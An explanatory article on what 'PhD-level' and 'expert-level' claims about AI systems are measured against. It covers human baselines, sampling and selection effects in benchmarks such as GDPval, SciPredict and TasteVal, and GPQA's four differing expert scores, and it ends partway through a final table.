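# What claims of expert-level AI performance are measured against

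## What a "PhD-level" or "expert-level" claim compares

A human baseline is the result that a defined group of people achieve on the same test as an AI system, and evaluators compare the system's score with it. If evaluators chose those people for a qualification, a job or a record in the field, it is an expert baseline. Anyone who calls a system "PhD-level", "expert-level" or "better than experts" is comparing it with people in this way, but does not always say which people, and sometimes nobody has measured any humans.

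*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, notes that evaluators often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence. It also warns that "expert" can be interpreted in many ways. A person can have real expertise that has little to do with the threat in question.

### Two claims and their five parts

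In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. With the company's new model, GPT-5, he said "it really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", specifically a PhD-level expert, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. A month earlier Elon Musk had called the chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything".

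The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar-sounding claim that December. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of a report that drew on two years of testing, the institute wrote that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology".

A claim of "PhD-level" or "expert-level" performance has five parts: a set of tasks, a group of people, the conditions they worked under, a statistic that reduces their results to one number, and a rule for saying that the AI has won. The breakdown below shows these parts for the two claims, using biology to represent the institute's two subjects.

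| Part | Altman on GPT-5 | AI Security Institute on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "Any topic" | More than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, computational tools and general knowledge |
| People | An unspecified PhD-level expert | PhD holders or equivalent professionals |
| Conditions | A conversation | Not given beside the result; the institute links to an account of its methods |
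| Summary statistic | None | Average score, 38% for the experts |
| Rule for winning | It "feels like" talking to the expert | The best model scores above the experts' average |

Unlike Altman's claim, which rests on an impression, the AI Security Institute's rests on a measurement, but it is still easy to misread. The institute puts the best models up to 60% above the expert baseline in relative terms, which works out at roughly 61% of the marks against the experts' 38%. A reader who sees only the words "far surpassed" could think the models get nearly everything right. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes a narrower claim that names the tasks, saying that systems outperform PhD-level researchers "on scientific knowledge tests".

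OpenAI published test results alongside Altman's remark, on its launch page *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a mathematics contest for high school students, and the more powerful GPT-5 pro scored 88.4% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The page's one direct comparison with working professionals used an internal set of tasks from more than 40 occupations, on which GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". This measure counts ties in the model's favour. Two equally good experts compared this way would each be rated "comparable or better" at least half the time on average, and more often if ties were common. The figure is therefore consistent with a model about level with the experts or somewhat below them, depending on how many of those cases were ties. The phrase "PhD-level intelligence" appears on the same page in a passage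 about tone, where OpenAI promises less flattery and fewer emojis.

Changing one part of the comparison can change the result even when the model stays the same. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, gives an example. A version of o1 with extra training in programming attempted the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

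Readers often cannot check these parts. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the people tested. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, McCaslin and colleagues drew up a reporting standard that would provide much of this missing information in the field it covers. Evaluators who follow it would report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any difference between the human test and the AI's.

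### The statistical terms in one example

Suppose eight people with PhDs in biology take a 100-question test and get 32, 44, 44, 44, 50, 50, 62 and 74 questions right. Their average, 50, is the expert baseline. They matter mainly as stand-ins for a wider group, the reference population, which here might be everyone with a biology PhD.

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Calculating it means squaring each person's distance from the average of 50, averaging the eight squares and taking the square root. The squares add up to 1,152, so their average is 144 and the SD is 12 questions.

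An AI system then takes the test and gets 60 right. Its score is 10 questions above the baseline, which is 20% higher in relative terms, or 0.83 SD. It scores higher than six of the eight people, which puts it at the 75th percentile (the percentage of a stated group that scores below a given result), and lower than the other two. "AI outperforms PhD biologists by 20%" and "a quarter of PhD biologists still beat AI" are both accurate reports of this result.

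Eight people is also a small sample. Paid volunteers are seldom a random sample of all biology PhD holders, but even if these were, the standard 95% confidence interval for that population's average would run from about 39 to 61. The AI's score of 60 falls inside that range, so we can't rule out that biology PhD holders do just as well on average.

Who is in the comparison group matters as much as how many people are in it. Adding eight undergraduates who average 26, none of whom reaches 60, lowers the human baseline for all sixteen people to 38. It also raises the AI from the 75th percentile to about the 88th, although the AI's score is unchanged.

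OpenAI placed its programming model at the 49th percentile among entrants to the Olympiad in Informatics, but ahead of 93% of competitors on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The problems and rules differed, but much of the gap is probably because countries select their Olympiad entrants, while anybody can sign up to Codeforces.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the contradiction between headlines about AI and human ability to the choice of people that models are compared with, and to the mix of tasks in each test. They object that AI researchers tend to compare models with people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. They propose using the whole world's population as the reference group instead. They rate the difficulty of a question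 as −log<sub>B</sub>(p), where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate from test data. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. A model's level then means the same thing on any test. The weak point is the estimate of p, because nobody has tested a sample of all humanity. Romero and colleagues start from groups who have taken a test, such as the school pupils in the international PISA survey, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They report low errors for the best version of this method where they could check it, on subgroups of people who had taken the tests. That is some reassurance, though extrapolating to the world's population is a much bigger step than extrapolating from one part of a survey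 to the rest.

### Three meanings of "PhD-level"

People use "PhD-level" for at least three different things, so better statistics would not settle what the phrase means. It can mean that a system knows what a PhD holder knows, scores as PhD holders do on some test, or does what a PhD holder does at work.

People often treat a model's test score as evidence of broader knowledge or of the work it can do. OpenAI avoided this in 2024 when it reported that o1 had beaten people with PhDs, whom it had recruited to answer GPQA questions. It added that the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD holder would be expected to solve. The underlying issue is what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test score reflects the ability that the tester wants to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model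 evaluations* (2026) applies the concept to AI and discusses what would justify saying that a model possesses "scientific knowledge". The paper also notes that "superhuman" performance on a benchmark may mean only that the model beat the average human accuracy on those questions.

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, tried to give the phrase a usable definition a month after Altman's remark, in a post on the blog *Computational Complexity* titled *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). He proposed the ability to "understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field", rather than knowledge, which anyone can look up. Many doctoral programmes test this ability with an oral exam, in which examiners ask the candidate about papers assigned in advance. Fortnow gave GPT-5 a small version of this exam on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the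 shortest route through a network. One paper proves that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not. Fortnow found the answers more technical than he would have liked, but judged that GPT-5 "would likely have passed the oral exam".

The exam used one examiner and two papers, and no doctoral students answered the same questions, so the pass doesn't show how the model compares with people. A reader of Computational Complexity wrote that oral exams work on humans because humans cannot remember large amounts of material without understanding it. A language model may be able to, in which case an examiner learns less from its pass than from a student's. Another reader wanted a stricter definition, which would require a system that a supervisor can direct to write a thesis with publishable results.

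Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told a summit in September 2025 that talk of "PhD intelligences" was "nonsense", as Tangermann reported in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. Hassabis granted that the systems had "some capabilities that are PhD level", but he complained that they were not capable in general and could still slip on high school mathematics or simple counting if a user put the question a certain way. He was speaking about competitors and about the models of 2025, but his objection identifies a weakness that an average score hides. People who hire an expert expect good work on hard problems and very few absurd mistakes on easy ones, and two test-takers with the same average can differ completely in how often they make such mistakes.

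Fortnow wrote that earning a PhD takes significant original research, which language models for the most part had not achieved "(yet)". Later systems have come closer. In The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a researcher in statistical genetics describes giving nine project ideas to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The ideas came from a list kept for PhD rotations, the short trial projects that new doctoral students do before choosing a laboratory. The researcher concluded that models "can now mimic PhD-level capabilities", using "PhD-level" to describe research work.

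"PhD-level" could fairly describe work from any stage of a doctorate, so it matters which stage the work resembles. Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, by a physicist who supervises doctoral students, describes how theory students progress. They typically take classes in the first year and start on well-defined projects in the second, with established methods and a clear endpoint. From the third year on, they choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. The genetics prompts each defined a specific quantity to estimate, which puts them nearer to the second year than the fourth.

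### What a doctorate certifies

A PhD certifies that its holder has made an original contribution to knowledge, which is narrower than command of a whole subject. In the UK, every doctorate requires such a contribution, through either original research or an original application of existing knowledge, according to the *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) from the QAA, the country's quality agency for higher education. At least two examiners, usually including one from outside the university, read the thesis and question the candidate about it. The national descriptor, which the UKCGE's *About Postgraduate Research* reproduces, requires new knowledge that is good enough to pass peer review and be published, and that extends the frontier of the discipline.

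Doctoral candidates do not all sit the same exam. Some programmes include taught modules that candidates must pass, but the final award depends on the thesis or an equivalent body of work, and on the oral examination. The QAA calls doctorates the most individually distinct of academic qualifications. Two biologists may earn doctorates, one after four years studying a single protein and the other after four years studying eel migration, without being examined on each other's topics.

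A broad question test, by contrast, samples a whole field, allows limited room for each answer, and uses problems whose answers are already known. The skills partly overlap, since the QAA also expects doctoral graduates to find, analyse and evaluate knowledge from many sources and to think critically about problems. But PhD holders who average 38% on the AI Security Institute's biology questions have not fallen short of their degree, because most of the questions are probably outside their specialty. A model that scores 61% on the same questions has shown wider coverage than those people, but its score does not show whether it could have written any of their theses.

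## How the human experts are chosen

The AI Security Institute's 38% for biologists comes from people who answered the questions. Many tests labeled "expert-level" have no such figure. An expert standard can come from experts writing the questions, from the test's authors estimating how an expert would do, or from evaluators recruiting experts and testing them. Only the last gives an expert baseline, though the first two still provide some information.

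### Experts who write the questions

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test in which the experts who wrote the questions set the standard. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data for AI developers, collected about 2,500 questions from close to a thousand specialists in a wide range of academic subjects. The organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Each question's author supplied a definite answer, which serves as the key. The organisers published scores for models but did not recruit people to sit the exam.

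OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 model, includes a table of exam results in which the highest scores are 65.0% with software tools and 59.1% without. The table covers only AI models, so readers can't tell whether an expert would score above or below 65%. It also isn't obvious which expert to use for comparison. A classicist who wrote three of the questions could answer those three and perhaps a few others. The answer key combines the knowledge of a thousand people, each working only in their own subject. No individual performs at that level, so a model could outscore every living expert long before it came near 100%.

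The organisers removed questions that models could answer, so the first models to take the exam were bound to do badly, regardless of how they compared with people.

OpenAI's FrontierScience, published in December 2025, has the same gap, since it reports models' scores on both of its parts but none for people. One part consists of short-answer problems written by former medallists of the international science olympiads. The other consists of longer research tasks written by scientists with PhDs, each with a ten-point marking scheme. The word "expert-level" in the subtitle, "Evaluating AI's ability to perform expert-level scientific tasks", therefore describes the people who set the tasks.

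A test also contains any mistakes its authors made. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The auditors separated model errors from grading errors and errors in the benchmark itself. After they corrected the grading and repaired or dropped the flawed material, leading benchmarks were close to saturation, meaning the best models had few marks left to gain. When the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers, so part of the gap between its score and 100% comes from errors in the key.

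### An estimate in place of a score

Some papers state how long an expert would need without timing a group of experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. According to the paper, a world expert working without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties would take considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's agent software Codex, solved 49 of the 50 with web access, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem, and 46 without web access.

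The figure of "about a day" is based mostly on judgement, with a little timing. In one problem, the solver has to find the Page time, a quantity from black hole physics, for a particular arrangement. The published calculation is for five dimensions, so the solver must rework its equations for four and then solve them numerically. One of the physicists who did the published calculation took about a day to do this. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents only a small number of experts could have solved the problem, and that they would have needed several days. For this problem, the "world expert" who needs about a day is someone who did the original work.

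This probably holds for much of the collection. The organisers invited experts they knew, and 32 of the paper's 35 authors contributed problems. Contributors most often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The contributors could then reuse their own code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation before starting on the new part.

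Chandra and colleagues conclude that the agents' calculating abilities "now match those of world experts". No physicists were given the problems to solve as a fresh test, so the comparison is with the contributors' own solutions, which some contributors had used AI to reach. The organisers initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but when they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After correction, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. This is evidence for the claim, but the organisers describe rechecking solutions where Astra's answer differed from the expert's, so an error that Astra shared with the expert could have gone unnoticed.

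Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve, which Humanity's Last Exam did not, so their selection did not push the scores down. The 98% covers one part of a physicist's job, because all 50 problems are what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend an existing result. In the team's experience, agents still need human direction for the earlier steps of choosing a question worth asking and turning it into a calculation.

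### Three groups of recruited experts

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, tests whether language models can predict the results of experiments. Its 405 tasks in physics, chemistry and biology come from studies published after March 2025, too recent for the models to have learned the results in training. One group of experts wrote the questions, and a separate group answered them, getting about 20% right. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%.

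The experts' 20% accuracy is low largely because nobody can predict many of these outcomes without doing the experiment. The experts could tell which ones. They rated each question for how feasible it was to answer by reasoning alone, and got about 5% right where they gave the lowest rating and about 80% where they gave the highest. The models also rated the questions, but their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

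The experts' low scores also make "exceeds human experts" a weaker claim than it sounds. Two-fifths of SciPredict's questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If each has one correct option, someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would still score between 10% and 13%. The experts did not score far above that, and the best model beat them by about six points. Across models, SciPredict scores correlated only moderately (about 0.46) with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote.

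*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at designing and interpreting experiments in AI research. It has eight tasks, such as choosing the training data for a language model. The person or model under test describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carries it out for everyone on a single graphics processor. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, assigned at least two to each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline. On average, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the model to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

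OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and social workers. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked the human's work against a model's, with both unlabeled. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In the first results, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

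That share has since risen considerably. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and reported that it won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons with professionals' work. The figure was 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of those remaining losses may be differences of opinion, because graders disagree often enough that even a model that was better at everything would sometimes lose. In the original study, two human graders agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked more experts to re-grade comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of the new ratings favored the model's work.

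More recent figures are less informative about how models compare with people. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests models, runs its own adaptation of the tasks and rates models in Elo points, as in chess. Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra would win about 44% of their head-to-head comparisons. The gap doesn't show how either model compares with a human expert such as a film editor.

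### From a population to a few dozen people

Evaluators make a series of choices about who counts as, for example, "experts in biology," and each choice affects whose answers enter the average.

OpenAI defined the reference population for GDPval unusually carefully. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the occupations in each with the highest total earnings, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. A language model, GPT-4o, judged which parts of each job counted as digital. Together, the chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. These rules favor large or well-paid groups of people who work at a computer, and they leave out bricklayers and bus drivers. A claim that a model is "better than professionals" on GDPval therefore applies only to professionals of this kind, and only to the parts of their job that produce a file.

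SciPredict and TasteVal define their reference populations more loosely. For SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues sought active specialists in each question's subfield. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn sought people with research experience directly related to the task. Neither description specifies whether the baseliners should resemble typical researchers in the field or the strongest ones, and a model could easily beat the typical researchers but lose to the strongest.

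Evaluators can only test people they can reach. TheoPhysEval recruited through its organisers' acquaintances and acknowledges that this influenced which areas of physics its problems cover. Jaffe and Sherburn list employers where their baseliners had recently worked, "including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research, and the University of Oxford", but don't say how they found the baseliners. The list also doesn't show how many of the 24 had worked at each employer.

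SciPredict shows more clearly how a recruitment channel affects who is chosen, because Sehwag and colleagues published their experts' countries of origin. A third of the baseliners were from the United States, 17.9% from Argentina, 15.4% from the United Kingdom, 7.7% from Mexico and 5.1% from Colombia. British universities award far more doctorates than Argentine ones, so this group is not a cross-section of the world's scientists. The question writers, recruited in a separate round for the same project, were a different mix, with 14.3% each from the United States and India, 13.6% from the United Kingdom and 7.3% from Argentina. Whether the mix affects the score depends on how comparable qualifications from different countries are, and people may not have trained in their country of origin.

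SciPredict describes its baseliners in percentages and gives no head-count. The smallest group that fits all eleven percentages, which cover degrees, fields and countries, has 39 people, and the next smallest has 78. A group of 39 would include 29 people with doctorates, seven with master's degrees and three with bachelor's degrees. Thirteen would be from the United States and seven from Argentina. Seven would be physicists, who had to cover nine subfields, from plasmas to particle physics.

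A similar calculation suggests that the experts' 20% represents 82 correct answers out of 405, with one human answer per question. Their accuracy was 23.15% in biology, 26.00% in physics and 8.82% in chemistry, which matches 47 correct answers out of 203, 26 out of 100 and 9 out of 102. If so, each baseliner answered about ten questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts' accuracy runs from about 16% to 24%. The interval should be somewhat wider, because answers from the same person are not independent. The best models scored up to 26%, so they were probably ahead of this group, but not by a wide margin.

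**Screening.** OpenAI set the most requirements for GDPval's experts. They needed at least four years in their occupation and a strong résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The average expert had 14 years of experience, and their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Kmart.

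The four-year rule excludes beginners. The record of promotion selects for people whom employers have rewarded, some of whom may now do less hands-on work than their juniors. The interview, training and quiz favour people who follow instructions carefully. This affects the comparison, because failure to follow instructions was the most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost in the first round. GDPval's experts are therefore successful mid-career professionals, probably better than the median worker in the same job. Patwardhan and colleagues valued the experts' time at the median wage for each occupation, and note that this likely understates what such experienced people would cost.

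Of the people who answered SciPredict's questions to set the human baseline, 74.4% held a doctorate, 17.9% had a master's degree as their highest qualification and 7.7% a bachelor's. Fewer of the question writers, 54.5%, held doctorates. The baseline score of 20% is therefore not the score of PhD holders alone, although it may be close to it. A credential also doesn't show whether a person is good at predicting experimental results, and few scientists have kept a record of how often they do so correctly.

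Because a doctorate covers so little of a subject, evaluators try to give people questions from their own subfield. On GDPval the match is as close as it can be, because the professional who did the human work also supplied the task, choosing a kind of job they knew well from their own career. This gives the humans an advantage, which makes the models' recent win rates more impressive.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to improve the match after recruitment by paying each baseliner to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. During this time the baseliners saw only a high-level summary of the problem. The reading should have raised the human scores, particularly for anyone who had been away from the topic for a while. The baseline therefore represents specialists who have just spent up to two working days refreshing their knowledge, which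 most researchers don't do before an ordinary week of work.

Sehwag and colleagues write that they matched 33 subfields to individual specialisations, so that people answered questions "within their area of active research expertise". Their table of the experts' specialties is hard to reconcile with this. It lists zoology under both quantum and atomic physics and particle physics. Someone whose field was digital technologies in education appears under catalysis and polymer chemistry, and a software engineer under immunology. The match looks much closer for inorganic chemistry, where the table lists only analytical, environmental and inorganic chemists.

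The table does not show how many questions each person answered. A single mistaken assignment or a clerical error could explain the zoologist's entry, and people sometimes know more than their field label suggests. Poorly matching experts to questions lowers the human score, which would make the models look better by comparison. But poor matching can't fully explain the experts' 9% in chemistry, because the models also tended to do worst in that subject.

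Jaffe and Sherburn put the cost of their baseliners' time at $119 an hour. The median baseliner worked 67 hours, and an average human attempt cost $9,123 including computing, compared with $282 for an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. Over a full working year, $119 an hour comes to about $240,000, which is generous for a university researcher but probably less than a senior researcher at a leading AI laboratory earns. An offer like this selects for people with 67 hours to spare, because the busiest experts, who are often the most in demand, are the most likely to decline.

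Money also limits how many people evaluators can test. At TasteVal's prices, 24 attempts cost roughly $219,000, for an average of three people per task. With so few people, one unusually strong recruit can set the standard for a task. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 expert hours creating the SciPredict questions, or about $46 an hour. The people who later answered the questions as the human baseline may have earned a different rate. OpenAI describes GDPval's experts as well compensated.

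**Dropout.** People who agree to take part don't always finish, and those who leave are rarely a random selection. The eight biologists' scores averaged 50 out of 100. If the person with 32 and one of those with 44 had become discouraged and quit, the remaining six would have averaged 54. The AI's lead would have shrunk from ten questions to six, although nobody's ability, including the AI's, had changed. Dropout can also lower the human average, if the strongest people get bored or find better-paid work. Jaffe and Sherburn report on 24 baseliners and 24 human attempts but don't say whether anyone else started and gave up. Dropout is a greater concern for long tasks, because a person has many more chances to quit during 67 hours of work than during a short quiz.

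The errors from these steps bias the comparison in different directions. GDPval's screening and close matching of people to tasks tend to make the human side strong, and so do TasteVal's paid reading and use of the best attempt. SciPredict's mixed degrees and odd assignments probably make its human side weaker than a group of true specialists would be. A model that beats "experts" on GDPval or TasteVal has therefore passed a higher bar than one that beats them on SciPredict. The table shows who the experts were in each of the six tests.

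| Test | Who stood for "the expert" | What qualified them | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | The question writers, each in their own subject | Specialist knowledge, and a question that models of the time could not answer | None |
| FrontierScience | The people who set the tasks | An olympiad medal or a PhD | None |
| TheoPhysEval | A "world expert" as the authors imagine one | For the problem writers, an invitation from organisers who knew them | About a day or less per problem, by estimate |
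| SciPredict | Probably 39 recruited scientists | Mostly doctorates, with uneven specialty match | About 20% correct |
| TasteVal | The best of two or more researchers per task, from 24 in all | Related research experience, plus 4 to 16 hours of paid reading | Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing to match it |
| GDPval | The professional who supplied the task | At least four years in the job, a record of promotion, an interview and a quiz | Ahead of GPT-5.5 in about 15% of comparisons |

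## The GPQA science test and its several expert scores

Each of the six tests in that table has at most one human result. GPQA, the science test most closely tied to the phrase "PhD-level", has four expert scores: 65%, about 70%, 74% and about 81%. People often quote them as though they were interchangeable. Depending on which one is used, OpenAI's released models overtook the experts in September 2024 or in April 2025.

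### What GPQA asks

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to make them too hard for a clever non-specialist with a search engine.

Inspect Evals' *GPQA* reproduces a test question about two quantum states, one lasting a billionth of a second and the other a hundred-millionth. The test-taker must pick the energy difference large enough to tell them apart. The shorter a state lasts, the more uncertain its energy is. The larger uncertainty here is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, so a difference of a ten-thousandth is big enough and the other three options are far too small. An outsider could look up every term in the question and still not know which formula to apply.

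Two other experts in the same field and three skilled people from outside it then tried to answer each question. They are called validators because their answers also helped Rein's team judge whether a question was sound. The outsiders could use the web and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The team paid experts almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole test cost about $120,000.

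Most scores AI developers report come from a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. A question qualified if both expert validators agreed with its author's answer, or if one agreed and the other had made a clear mistake. It was excluded if two or more of the three outsiders answered it correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models independently.

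GPQA's association with doctorates owes much to the launch of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model beat the recruited PhD holders on the Diamond questions, and OpenAI announced that it "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy". Developers have since routinely included Diamond in the tables they publish with new models.

OpenAI cautioned that the result didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, and that caveat applies even within the test's own subjects. On a single attempt at each question, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, for a combined score of 77.3%. Comparing three models' subject scores with their totals shows that biology makes up only about a tenth of Diamond, or roughly 19 questions, so the overall result mostly reflects physics and chemistry. Without the experts' scores by subject, we can't tell whether o1 outscored the chemists on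 the chemistry questions.

### Which people and which questions

The 65% is the original expert validators' score on the full collection, including the questions left out of Diamond. An answer counted as correct if it matched the question author's own.

The 74% comes from marking the same validators' answers to the same questions more leniently. Rein's team read the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the question's author, the validator described having made a mistake. Counting those answers as correct adds a quarter of the missing 35%, or nearly 9 points, to the original 65%. The 74% is a useful estimate of how many questions have an answer that experts accept. It is less useful as a human baseline, because it doesn't count the experts' careless mistakes against them, while models' scores get no such adjustment.

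The original validators scored 81.2% on Diamond alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. If each question had two expert answers, both validators were right on roughly three-fifths of the 198 questions, and only one was right on the rest.

The figure of about 70% comes from PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024. They also answered the Diamond questions, and scored 69.7% according to a chart OpenAI published. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people took part. The score matches 138 correct answers out of 198, so there may have been only one human answer per question. In that case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 76%, just below o1's 77.3%.

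| Expert score | People | Questions | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's original expert validators | Full collection | Matches the author's answer |
| 74% | GPQA's original expert validators | Full collection | As above, but forgiving clear mistakes |
| About 70% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Matches the author's answer |
| 81.2% | GPQA's original expert validators | Diamond | Matches the author's answer |

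### Why agreement between experts raises their score

The original validators rose from 65% to 81.2% without anybody's knowledge improving, because their own answers had helped to decide which questions stayed in.

Suppose two chemists answer the same 25 questions, all sound and equally hard, and each gets 15 right, or 60%. Both are right on 9 questions, only one is right on 12 (six each), and both are wrong on 4. Keeping only the 9 questions that both got right would raise their scores to 100%, regardless of how much chemistry they knew.

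Diamond's rule is looser. Suppose the editor also keeps 6 of the 12 questions that only one chemist got right, because Ann admits a clear mistake on three of them and Ben on the other three. Each chemist then has 12 of the 15 remaining questions right, so their score rises from 60% to 80%.

Carla, a third chemist of the same ability, takes the 15 remaining questions for the first time. She should get about 9 right, or 60%, since these questions are no easier than the ones the editor dropped. Ann and Ben do better than Carla because the editor tended to keep the questions they had happened to do well on.

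Real questions vary in difficulty, and some have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. Rein's team removed many of those by requiring agreement, so experts whose answers weren't used to select the questions should also do somewhat better on Diamond than on the full collection. OpenAI's recruits were such experts, and their 69.7% on Diamond falls between the original validators' 65% on the full collection and 81.2% on Diamond. If the recruits were exactly as able as the validators, about 5 points of the validators' 16-point rise would come from clearer or easier questions, and the other 11 or 12 from selecting questions by the validators' own answers. The recruits may have been weaker or stronger, so this split is only a rough guide.

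Of the four figures, 69.7% is the fairest to compare with an AI system's score. It comes from the same 198 questions that the models answer, and neither the recruits nor the models influenced the choice of questions.

### How the figures get mixed

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that ranks models, describes Diamond as the hardest 198 questions in GPQA, "where PhD experts achieve 65% accuracy" and skilled non-experts reach 34%. Both numbers are for the full GPQA set. The 34% can't be right for Diamond, because no more than one in three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, so their average can't exceed 33.3%. Diamond is also the hardest part of GPQA only for non-experts. The original experts found it easier than the rest, and scored 16 points higher on it than the page reports.

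OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), the page that introduced FrontierScience, reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, "below the expert baseline of 70%", and that GPT-5.2 scored 92%. That baseline did not exist until ten months later, when OpenAI published the result of the experts it had recruited. The expert scores from 2023 were those of GPQA's original validators. The mix-up does not affect the argument here, because 39% is below all four expert figures and 92% is above them.

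It would matter on Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests that the UK government hosts. The GPQA page there gives the experts' accuracy as 65% at the top and as 69.7% further down, where it credits the higher number to GPQA's original paper rather than to OpenAI. The same page reports a run from December 2025 in which GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%. A reader who stops at the first expert figure will conclude that GPT-5.1 narrowly beat the experts, and one who reads on will conclude that it lost to them. (GPT-5.1 probably did little reasoning in that run, which took about two minutes for the whole test. Vals AI measured the model at 86.6%.)

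### When AI passed each figure

The crossing dates here all use models' Diamond scores, even for the 65% and 74% baselines, which come from the full collection. Those two comparisons aren't like-for-like, but people make them when they quote those figures beside a Diamond score.

GPT-4o, the older model that OpenAI compared with o1, scored 50.6% on a single attempt, lower than any of the expert figures. The newer model, o1, scored 77.3%, or 78.0% when it tried each question 64 times and its most common answer counted. It passed the 65%, 70% and 74% baselines at once, so all three give the same crossing date, 12 September 2024.

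The result differs slightly if only released models count. That day the public could use an early version, o1-preview, which scored 73.3% on a single attempt, just below 74%. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, it scored 78.3%.

Neither version reached the original validators' 81.2%. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, with passing that mark first, at 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI (2025) did not release o3 to the public until 16 April 2025, alongside the smaller o4-mini. The leaderboard site Steel.dev, citing OpenAI's published results, gives 83.4% for o3 and 81.3% for o4-mini, a tenth of a point above the validators.

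| Expert score | First OpenAI model above it on Diamond | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | o1-preview and o1 | September 2024 |
| About 70% | o1-preview and o1 | September 2024 |
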